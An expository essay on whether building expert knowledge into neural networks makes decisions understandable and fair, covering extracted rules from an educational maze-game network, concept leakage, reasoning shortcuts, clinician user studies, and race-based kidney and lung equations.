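Supporters of building expert knowledge into neural networks expect it to make decisions understandable as well as more accurate. The decisions are understandable only if the model relies on the concepts that experts named and each concept in the model represents what its name suggests. Even then, the explanations are useful only if they help teachers, doctors or judges make better decisions.

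### The rules from the maze game

Hooshyar and colleagues published the rules they extracted from the trained AutoThinking network, so anyone can check how much the network relies on programming concepts and skills. The rule for the final score adds the weighted outputs of five units and predicts a high score if the total is above 4.64. The "heads" are the spare hidden units, which have no assigned meaning.

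| Unit | Weight in the final score | Strongest inputs, with their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.83 | Conditionals and loops (3.00 each) |
| Skills | 2.00 | Debugging (2.63), simulation (2.34), functions (1.08) |
| Head 1 | 1.77 | Big cheese (0.81), functions (−0.44) |
| Head 2 | 2.42 | Big cheese (0.85), functions (−0.44) |
| Head 3 | 2.42 | Big cheese (0.85), functions (−0.44) |

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. A player with full marks for both concepts and skills therefore gets 0.83 + 2.00 = 2.83 from the named units, well short of 4.64. The network predicts a low score for that player unless the heads make up the difference. The heads can add up to 6.60, which is enough for a high score even if concepts and skills add nothing.

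Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that the heads represent the player's other skills, although the weights mainly reflect big cheese. Heads 2 and 3 are also nearly identical, so the network in effect counts one pattern twice. A teacher who wanted to know whether pupils should use functions would find that functions raise the skills output but lower all three heads.

Cheese also affects the named units. Small cheese has a weight of 0.25 in concepts and 0.21 in skills, but its effect depends on the scale of the inputs, which the study does not state. If the researchers rescaled every count to run from 0 to 1, cheese hardly matters. If they used raw counts, the model can rate a player as good at both concepts and skills even if the player has never used a loop, a conditional or the debugger. For example, if a player collects 60 small pieces of cheese using only 80 arrows, the cheese adds 14.7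 to the concepts unit and the arrows subtract 5.7. The resulting 9.0 is above that unit's threshold of 4.61, and the player also passes the threshold for skills, with 11.9 against 8.52.

The inputs seem more likely to be raw counts, because if they were on a scale from 0 to 1, all the positive inputs to the skills unit would add up to only 6.7, and no player could reach its threshold.

A patient teacher could learn from these rules that cheese matters a lot, and could ask the developer to disconnect it. But the rules would not show her whether a particular pupil understands loops, because the study had no separate test of programming knowledge to compare with the concepts unit.

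Hooshyar and colleagues say that the structure of Responsible-DKT, the knowledge-tracing model, shows the logic behind each prediction. It does show which mastery rule a pupil triggered and how much the rule contributed. But most of the prediction comes from the recurrent part, which summarises the pupil's answers as a list of unlabelled numbers.

### How this compares with LIME and SHAP

LIME explains one prediction by making many slightly altered copies of the pupil's record and running them through the network. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the network's outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and presents the features' weights as the explanation. SHAP estimates how much adding a feature's real value changes the prediction, on average, across many combinations of the other features.

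Both methods can create records that no real pupil could have, such as one of a player collecting 70 pieces of cheese without moving. The network never trained on such records, so its outputs for them may reveal little about how it treats real pupils. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness by building a model that discriminated by race on real records but based its decisions on a harmless feature for artificial ones. The explanations largely hid the discrimination.

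In a less dramatic example from the AutoThinking study, LIME gave almost the same explanation for the plain network's mistakes about three players. An explanation of a single prediction should depend on the player, but for all three LIME gave small cheese an importance of about 0.46, arrows 0.20 and hitting walls −0.58, even though one player had hit a wall nine times and another only twice.

Extracted rules come from the network's own weights and show the steps between inputs and output, which LIME and SHAP leave out. But a rule about "concepts" also gives those concepts names, which may be wrong. LIME explains a prediction using only measured features, so "small cheese" in its list means small cheese.

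### A correct concept with a hidden message

A concept bottleneck model makes its decision using only its scores for named concepts. But a score can carry more information than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call *concept leakage*.

Suppose a model scores pupils from 0 to 1 on whether they are fluent with fractions, and a score above 0.5 counts as a yes. Some fluent pupils fail the exam because they miss a lot of school, and absence is not on the list of concepts. If the two parts of the model train together, the first part can reduce the final error by giving 0.95 to fluent pupils who attend regularly and 0.62 to fluent pupils who don't. Both scores still count as a correct yes. With *F* as the fluency score, the second part can learn

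$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(0.8 - F)}}$$

This gives a 5% risk of failing at 0.95 and a 97% risk at 0.62. A teacher who looks up the pupil at 0.62 sees that she is fluent and almost certain to fail, but sees nothing about absence. If he confirms that she is fluent by changing 0.62 to 1, her risk drops to 2%. The model already classified her as fluent, so his change corrects no error and only removes the hidden information about her attendance.

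Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as the extra information that a concept score *ĉ* carries about the outcome *y*, compared with the true concept *c*:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0, \frac{I(\hat{c}, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

*H* is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and *I* is how much of it knowing the concept removes. Suppose 50 of 100 pupils are fluent, and 10 of them fail, as do all 50 who aren't fluent. Knowing who is fluent removes 63% of the uncertainty about who will fail. Scores like those in the example remove all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

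A model's accuracy does not show whether its concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on computer-drawn pictures of simple objects, and both got every concept and every final answer right. The researchers then replaced the concept scores with the true values, which should do no harm if the scores measure the named concepts. One model lost no accuracy, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than a decision part trained on the true values. Concept errors had counted a tenth as much in the second model's training as in the first's. In similar pairs of models on two other artificial datasets, the leakier model lost 30 points on one dataset and 14 on the other.

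The surest remedy is to train the two parts separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. This leaves no room for hidden information, but it can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. A leaky model can encode clues about the spread in its other scores, so a doctor who corrects the tumour grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Yes-or-no concepts prevent this, but they also stop the model from using those clues. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) likewise warns that basing decisions on the concepts alone can make them much less accurate.

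A milder remedy is to give concept errors more weight in training. In the tests by Parisini and colleagues, this reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight could stop a model from learning its main task.

A design from November 2026 may offer a better compromise. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage, which occurs when concepts carry information beyond their official meaning. The test shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer matched the image or the answer, and then retrained the model. If a model still predicts well after that, its concepts must be leaking. The new design showed no sign of leakage, while an older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

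A low leakage score can also mean that a model isn't using its concepts to make predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found leakage of 0.0017 in a design called ECBM, compared with 0.0523 in an ordinary bottleneck model. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain the decision, even if they are free of leakage.

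### Right answers from the wrong concepts

The driving system described earlier, which treats pedestrians as red lights and still stops correctly, has a more basic fault than leakage. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this fault a *reasoning shortcut*, where the model predicts accurately and follows the rules but gets the concepts wrong. Reasoning shortcuts can occur when developers supply the rules and the final answers but no labels for the concepts, which is how Hooshyar and colleagues trained the AutoThinking network.

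Suppose a school's rule is to offer help to any pupil who has weak number skills or is often absent. A pupil can have neither problem, only weak skills, only absences, or both. The records show who got help but not why. Marconato and colleagues count the possible shortcuts with a formula that, for a case like this, amounts to

$$\text{shortcuts} = \#\{\alpha : \text{rule}(\alpha(g)) = \text{rule}(g) \text{ for every } g\} - 1$$

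Here *g* is a pupil's true combination of problems and *α*(*g*) is the combination the network assigns. A pupil with neither problem gets no help, so the network must identify that combination correctly to fit the records. The other three combinations all lead to help, so the network can assign any of these three to each. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible versions of *α*. One is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts that also fit the records perfectly, so records from more pupils would not rule them out.

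There would be no shortcuts if the school recorded which kind of help each pupil got (none, tutoring, attendance support or both), because each combination would lead to a different answer. Giving one part of the network only the test answers and another only the attendance register would also work, because only the correct assignment would fit. Inputs are harder to separate in a photograph of a street, where the pedestrians and the traffic lights are in the same picture.

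Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if people only need accurate predictions that obey the rules. But they make explanations false, as when the car stops for a pedestrian and the stated reason is a red light. They can also undermine formal safety checks. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active, but this would not guarantee that the car stops for real pedestrians if the concept did not respond to them.

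Another shortcut is for a network to avoid the logic penalty by satisfying the rule "if A, then B" through predicting that A is false. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) warns that this causes the most trouble when labels are few and training relies mainly on the rules.

### What it takes to fix the meanings

The obvious remedy is to label some concepts, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tried to do with very few labels in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their method computes a typical representation of each concept from the labelled examples, then assigns each new case to the concept whose representation is closest. The table shows how well DeepProbLog, which joins a neural network to a logic program, recognised concepts with and without this method. F1 combines recall with the share of detections that are correct.

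| Task | Labels added | Concept F1 without the method | Concept F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding handwritten digits | One image per digit | 4% | 96% |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | One image per concept | 25% | 94% |
| Real driving scenes | 126 images, each labelled for 21 concepts | 8% | 16% |

In the digit task, the system trained on the sums of pairs of digits. Without labels, it recognised only 8% of the digits correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Ten labelled images almost completely corrected this. In the driving scenes, 2,646 yes-or-no labels (126 × 21) raised F1 by only 8 points, and results varied by about 15 points between runs, so the gain may be due to chance. Results in a school or hospital should be closer to those for the driving scenes, because the concepts there are also harder to recognise than handwritten digits.

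The method also depends on a labelled example of nearly every concept. On the coloured shapes, F1 fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled example and to 42% when two had none. Marconato and colleagues say that finding effective remedies that don't need much labelling is an open problem.

Developers can at least look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) checks whether only one assignment of meanings satisfies a set of rules. When more than one does, the usual cause is symmetry. For example, "weak skills or absences" means the same thing with the two conditions swapped, so the network cannot learn from the rule which condition is which.

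### Pneumonia and asthma

The best evidence for readable models is a case in which people found a dangerous error by reading one. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a method that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

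The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would have denied them that treatment. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

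*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) returned to the problem using generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. The effect of asthma appeared as a single term that a doctor could read and change. The model was about as accurate as a random forest, so making it readable sacrificed little or no accuracy.

This model avoids the problems above because it has no concepts to infer. "Asthma" is an entry in the patient's record, and doctors can see how much it contributes to the score. Reading the model also let them find a mistake nobody had anticipated, whereas a developer would have had to anticipate it to build in a constraint that asthma never lowers the risk.

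The method is harder to apply to X-rays or essays because a network first has to infer the concepts from them. It also requires a reader who knows the subject well enough to notice when a rule looks wrong. Someone without medical training might have mistaken the asthma rule for a real medical finding.

### Whether people decide better

Finding an error in a model before anyone uses it is different from using the model every day to make better decisions about patients or pupils. Stan and colleagues recommend user studies for any high-stakes use. None of the three education studies by Hooshyar's team tested whether teachers made better decisions with the extracted rules.

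In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that justifies its diagnoses with the features dermatologists look for, which is close to giving concept-based reasons. Dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with the AI's advice than alone. Adding the reasons increased their trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but hardly improved their accuracy compared with advice alone.

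Extra trust is dangerous if the advice is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were old, lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice, so the explanations gave little protection. These explanations were heat maps, and named concepts might have made the bias easier to spot.

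Readable models don't automatically solve this either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see a simple formula with two features were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who could see inside a model were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The pneumonia researchers were experts looking for faults in a model as a whole, which may be a better use of readability than checking individual predictions.

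*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that had similar results. In one, explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice but no more accurate. In another, explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions worse.

In their own experiment, Daish and colleagues asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates based on real criminal records. Each person decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation from an AI system, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the system's ethnic bias. The experiment tested explanations of bias, not expert knowledge built into a model.

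| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and White candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

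Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer, since the gap fell from 26.6 to 11.1 points. But they measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, so chance inflates it, as it does ABROCA, and does so most when there are few decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points with four candidates from each group, and about 14 points with sixteen. That difference accounts for most of the reported improvement. Daish and colleagues say they simulated the design beforehand and found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the charts made people fairer.

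The charts could hardly have improved accuracy, because the researchers simulated the AI system and balanced its advice so that it was wrong half the time. This let them control how much bias people saw, but it meant that nobody could gain by learning when to trust the system. People also found the version with charts harder to use. Even after watching a video on how to read the charts, they correctly identified how biased the system was 65% of the time and which group the bias harmed 60% of the time.

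## When the expert knowledge is itself wrong or biased

Being able to read a model's rules protects people only if somebody notices a wrong rule and can get it changed. For more than 20 years, American laboratories multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by a fixed number that anybody could look up, and thousands of these patients lost time on the transplant waiting list as a result. An expert's claim can be false in general, or true for one group and false for another. It can rely on a category that others dispute, such as race, or go out of date while the software that uses it stays the same. The kidney formula had several of these faults.

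### A multiplier for Black patients

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by their glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which they clear waste from the blood. Measuring GFR directly takes a lot of work, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter badly. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a briefing for the board of the American transplant network, gives a normal estimate as above 90 for adults under 60. Patients on the kidney transplant list start to gain waiting time when their estimate falls to 20 or they begin dialysis, whichever comes first. Those who start gaining time earlier generally get a kidney sooner.

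The most common formula in the United States until 2021 was the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, which NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference* still lists. For a man whose creatinine *S* is above 0.9 mg/dL, it is

$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159 \text{ [if Black]}$$

Suppose two men aged 50 both have a creatinine of 3.69. The formula gives 18.0 for the White man, which is below the threshold of 20, so he starts to gain waiting time. It multiplies the Black man's result by 1.159, which gives 20.9, so he doesn't. He has to wait until his unadjusted figure falls to 17.3 (17.3 × 1.159 is about 20). If that figure drops by two points a year, he reaches the threshold about 16 months later than a White man with the same blood results.

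The practice began in 1999 with an older equation, which used a multiplier of 1.212. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the multiplier came from studies with small numbers of Black patients and a false theory about differences in creatinine. Black participants in those studies did have more creatinine on average at the same measured GFR. But the multiplier applied that average difference to every Black patient, and someone had to classify each patient as "Black" or "not Black" before using it.

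In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease, who reached the threshold of 20 sooner when the estimate of kidney function left out the multiplier. The common formulas also matched directly measured kidney function poorly, so none of them could be treated as the correct one.

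### The 2021 replacement

In July 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force on race in these formulas. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that after ten months the task force recommended that all American laboratories switch immediately to a new equation without race. The new equation gives 19.1 for both 50-year-old men, so the Black man now qualifies for waiting time. The White man still qualifies, but his estimate is a point higher, so he would have qualified slightly later than under the old formula.

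The equation's developers compared several versions with direct measurements in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black.

| Equation | Typical error, Black participants | Typical error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
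| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Deleting the multiplier reversed the direction of the typical error for Black participants and nearly doubled its size. The 2021 creatinine equation spreads the error across both groups. It is less fair than the old formula when judged by the difference between the groups' typical errors, which grew from 3.2 to 7.6, but fairer in that the two groups now get large errors about equally often. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites another study by Hsu and colleagues, in which leaving race out of creatinine equations increased bias and lowered accuracy.

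The direction of the error matters as well as its size, because an estimate that is too high delays a transplant, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug that is unsafe for failing kidneys. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so the table is weak evidence about patients near the threshold of 20.

Measuring a second substance, cystatin C, helped more than any way of handling race. Hsu and colleagues found that equations using cystatin C were equally accurate with or without race. The original experts had used race to make up for a poor measurement, and a better measurement removed most of the need to include it.

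### Giving back the waiting time

The transplant network banned race-based formulas on 27 July 2022. Its policy for correcting waiting times took effect on 5 January 2023 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). Hospitals had a year to search old laboratory results for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier. In one of Poff's examples, a patient's old estimate of 22 falls to 19 after recalculation, and the hospital backdates the waiting time. The network had planned to make this process voluntary but made it mandatory in response to public comments.

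Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's results. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access, With Pranav Garimella* (2026) reports that 21,119 patients received a median of 1.7 years of waiting-time credit, for a total of 51,061 years. Patients usually wait three to five years for a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so 1.7 years is a large part of the wait. The policy was associated with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a new kidney, the Arizona Daily Star reports.

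Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes a separate count in which 32% of listings received it. Some of the remaining candidates had presumably lost no time, for instance because their kidneys failed too quickly for the multiplier to matter, while others had lost time but could not prove it.

### How a formula gets into a neural network

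The kidney equation is a formula with a few fixed numbers, not a neural network. But hospital records contain its results, and developers train neural networks on those records.

The simplest way for flawed expert knowledge to enter a network is as an input. Suppose a network predicts kidney failure from a table that includes each patient's estimated GFR. Deleting the race column leaves the race multiplier in the estimates. If the table also includes creatinine, age and sex, the network can recover race, because an estimate of 20.9 where the formula without the multiplier would give 18.0 can only belong to a Black patient. When the label is directly observed, such as starting dialysis, the network can at least learn how an adjusted estimate of 20.9 relates to that outcome.

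Training cannot correct the formula in this way when the formula also supplies the labels. Suppose the network learns to predict who will reach 20 within a year, and the old formula determines who did. The Black man with an unadjusted 18.0 is then labeled "no". A network that fits these labels perfectly has learned the multiplier, and with more records it would only learn the multiplier more precisely. Recall, AUC and ABROCA would all look fine because they are calculated from the same labels.

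An expert's rule can also introduce the error through its inputs. The rule "If estimated GFR is 20 or less, refer for transplant" doesn't mention race, and a doctor who checked it would probably approve it, but the error is in the estimated GFR. To find it, a reviewer would have to trace every input back to the formula that produced it.

Replacing the formula also causes problems for a network trained on the old estimates. When the laboratory switches, the Black man's estimate drops from 20.9 to 19.1 and the White man's rises from 18.0 to 19.1, though their kidneys haven't changed. A network that tracks changes over time would record a decline in the first patient and an improvement in the second. NIDDK tells doctors to use a single equation when judging trends, and developers need to do the same by recalculating the old estimates with the new formula and retraining the network.

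The equation that experts recommend also varies by region. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, without the multiplier, and that equation is more accurate than the 2021 one for people who are not Black. An American network would therefore receive slightly different kidney function estimates for the same blood sample in a European hospital. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites early data in which the 2009 equation considerably overestimated kidney function in India. The equation had no multiplier for Indian patients, so the overestimate came from an equation that experts had fitted to other populations.

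### When leaving race out does harm

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested whether race should be left out of medical predictions, using data from 4,230 Californians who had had surgery for bowel cancer. They predicted whose cancer would return within three years, with and without race as an input, and flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5% for closer follow-up.

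| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarm rate, without race | False alarm rate, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Without race, the model missed recurrences at least two and a half times as often in every minority group as in White patients. Adding race narrowed that gap, because cancer returned more often in the minority groups and the model could now raise their predicted risks. But it did not find more recurrences overall. A rough count from the groups' sizes and recurrence rates gives about 34 missed cases with or without race. Adding race meant the model missed ten more cases among White patients and nine or ten fewer among minority patients.

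Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved predictions for minority patients. For Black patients, the evidence is mixed. With race included, their predicted risks matched actual recurrence rates better and the model missed about one fewer recurrence, but the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* calculates that a study of this size has essentially no power to show that White and non-White patients have equal miss rates, so if a version of the model appeared to have equal miss rates, that would be weak evidence that it did.

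Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give a reason why including race in an algorithm can help. Doctors know that a family history of bowel cancer raises a person's own risk. Among 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, a recorded family history was associated with 74% higher odds of developing the disease within ten years for White participants, but no increase for Black participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this mainly to worse records. Black participants were more likely not to know their family history, and fewer reported a case in the family, although they had slightly higher rates of the cancer themselves.

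A model without race gave family history the same weight for everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could determine who gets screened. The AUC for Black participants barely changed (0.608 to 0.611), so checking AUC alone would have missed this shift.

Missing reports probably don't explain the whole pattern. Suppose one person in ten has a family history, which doubles their risk from 1% to 2%, and half of those people don't report it. The people recorded as having no family history then have a risk of 1.05% instead of 1%, and the odds ratio falls only from 2.0 to 1.9. The link would vanish only if some reports of family history were also wrong, or if family history mattered less in this group for another reason. Chance may play a part, since the result for Black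 participants is compatible with a rise in the odds of up to 29%.

These cancer models learned how much weight to give race from patient outcomes, whereas the kidney formula used a multiplier fixed in advance. A higher predicted cancer risk also led to more care, while a higher estimate of kidney function led to less. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race can do harm if the model learns from a biased label, which would include any label that the old kidney formula produced.

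### What counts as normal lungs

Lung tests compare how much air a person can blow out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the expected amount also depended on race. The race-specific equations set expected lung function about 12% to 15% lower for Black people than for White people, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*.

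Suppose a White veteran and a Black veteran of the same age and height each blow out 3.0 litres in one second, and the expected figure for a White man is 4.0 litres. The White veteran is at 75% of normal, within the range that qualifies for a disability payment (71% to 80%). If the expected figure for a Black man is 13% lower, or 3.48 litres, the Black veteran is at 86% and gets no payment.

In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended interpreting lung function tests with an equation that ignores the patient's race. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that this equation is a weighted average of the race-specific ones, so it is "race-neutral" only in how doctors use it. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied it to a group of Black and White patients and found nearly 40% more Black patients with restricted lungs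 than the race-specific equations did.

Whether that helps a patient depends on how the diagnosis is used. Some patients will get earlier treatment, and others will have more trouble qualifying for an operation. Across the United States, the change could raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and cut those to White veterans by $0.5 billion. It could also change whether 2.28 million people meet the lung standard for firefighters, and a Black applicant who passed under the old equation might now fail.

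The two equations predict symptoms and deaths about equally well, so better data on those outcomes would not settle which is right. They differ in what they define as normal. If a group has smaller lungs partly because of polluted air or poverty, a separate norm for that group makes damaged lungs look healthy. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* adds that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever a patient's race, which counts against separate norms. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, argue that all such equations have limits and that doctors should reconsider decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. A network that receives "percentage of normal" as an input, or learns to predict "impaired", inherits whichever definition the hospital was using when it made its records.

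### A wrong theory of how pupils learn

A theory of learning can favour some pupils without mentioning any group. Many tutoring programs use knowledge tracing to decide when a pupil has mastered a skill and can move on. In 2019, Doroudi and Brunskill tested such decisions on simulated pupils. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, they found that the decisions can be inequitable when the program's model of learning is wrong. Simulation suits this question because the researchers know what each simulated pupil has learned, which school records don't show for real pupils.

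Slower learners lose out because they answer more questions before they learn the skill, and each one is another chance to appear to have mastered it by guessing. Suppose a program ends practice after two right answers in a row, the signal for mastery in Responsible-DKT, and pupils who lack the skill guess correctly 20% of the time. A pupil who needs three questions to learn the skill has a 7% chance of guessing correctly twice in a row before then, while a pupil who needs 15 has a 39% chance. The same rule is therefore far more likely to move the slower pupil on unprepared.

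Bayesian knowledge tracing weighs the evidence more carefully, but it usually applies one learning rate to every pupil. Suppose no pupil knows the skill at the start, and the program assumes a 20% chance of learning it after each question, a 20% chance of guessing correctly without it, and a 10% chance of slipping despite having it. If a pupil answers four questions and gets only the last three right, the program estimates a 98% chance that the pupil has mastered the skill. For a pupil whose chance of learning is really 5% per question, the correct estimate is 87%. Among 100 of these slower learners with the same answers, about 13 would still lack the skill, compared with the two implied by the program's estimate.

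Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a pupil has either mastered a skill or not, which may also be wrong, since many pupils improve gradually. A pupil who gets 60% of the questions right has a 22% chance of getting three in a row right, compared with less than 1% for a pupil who is only guessing. If the program started with a 50% estimate that the pupil had mastered the skill, those three answers would raise it to about 99%. Slower learners spend more time partway to mastery, so the program is more likely to stop their practice too early.

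Comparing prediction errors between groups can miss all this. These audits check whether the program correctly predicts a student's next answer, but if the program stops practice too early, the student never gives the answers that would have shown the mistake.

### Mistakes in the table of skills

Knowledge tracing also depends on a table that links each question to a skill. The Eedi data described earlier links 27,613 questions to 296 skills, and some of those links are probably wrong.

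Suppose a question requires both fractions and percentages, but the table lists it only under fractions. A pupil who is good at fractions but hasn't studied percentages gets it wrong. If the program was 90% sure that she knew fractions, one wrong answer lowers that to 53%, again assuming a 10% chance of a slip and a 20% chance of a correct guess. She then gets more practice in something she can already do. If a whole school teaches percentages later than others, all of its pupils will look weak at fractions, and a comparison between schools will show a gap caused by the error in the table.

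Training fixes only part of this. A network with a difficulty number for each question can learn that the question is hard, which improves its predictions. But it still counts a wrong answer as evidence about the student's grasp of fractions, because the table assigns the question to that skill. A program could flag questions whose answers correlate more strongly with answers to another skill's questions than with answers to other questions on their assigned skill, and a teacher could check them.

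### When training can repair a wrong rule

The case for encoding imperfect knowledge is that training will correct it. This can work in KBANN, as Towell and Shavlik intended with their DNA rules, because the rules only set the starting weights. With enough examples that contradict a rule, those starting weights no longer affect what the network learns.

A logic penalty behaves differently. Suppose the expert's rule is that pupils with weak number skills will fail, but a share *f* of them actually do. If the network gives all of these pupils the same risk *b*, and training charges λ for breaking the rule alongside each pupil's prediction error, the risk with the lowest total loss is

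$$b = \frac{f + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With *f* at 20% and λ at 1, the network predicts a 60% risk of failing, three times the true rate. The number of pupils does not appear in the formula, so the prediction is just as wrong with 100,000 pupils as with 100. The penalty has the same effect as adding one imaginary failing pupil for every real pupil. A developer has to reduce λ as the data grow so that the data can outweigh the rule. If the rule counts as 20 imaginary failing pupils in total, the prediction is still 60% with 20 real pupils but falls to 21% with 2,000.

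A rule that is wrong for only one group is harder to correct, because the majority's records still fit it. Suppose 80% of pupils with low scores for number skills fail, except among those who have just moved from another country, where only 20% do because their low scores reflect a new language. If newcomers make up a tenth of the low scorers, a network that can't tell them apart will predict a 74% risk of failure for everyone in the group. Training on more pupils won't change that unless the data has a column that identifies newcomers. A school that removes such columns for fairness also removes what the network needs to correct the rule. Zink and colleagues found much the same with family history and race.

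Training can't correct a rule if the labels contain the same mistake. A school can also make a false rule look true by acting on it. Suppose it expects pupils with weak number skills to fail and puts them in a lower track, where they learn less and then do fail. Its records will then support the rule, and a network trained on them would learn the rule even if nobody had built it in.

Training can also damage a rule that was right. Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that the rules they extract from a trained network can help refine the original educational knowledge. But in their maze game, training added cheese to the unit for programming concepts. An expert who accepted that change would be altering a theory of programming to fit the way the game is scored.

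In the ProbLog4Fairness experiments described earlier, deliberately supplying a badly wrong rate of bias did harm, and training had no way to correct it. To test something closer to the kidney problem, researchers could build a rule that is false for one group into a network, train the network on labels produced by that rule, and then compare its predictions with a direct measurement.

### Whether people find and change written rules

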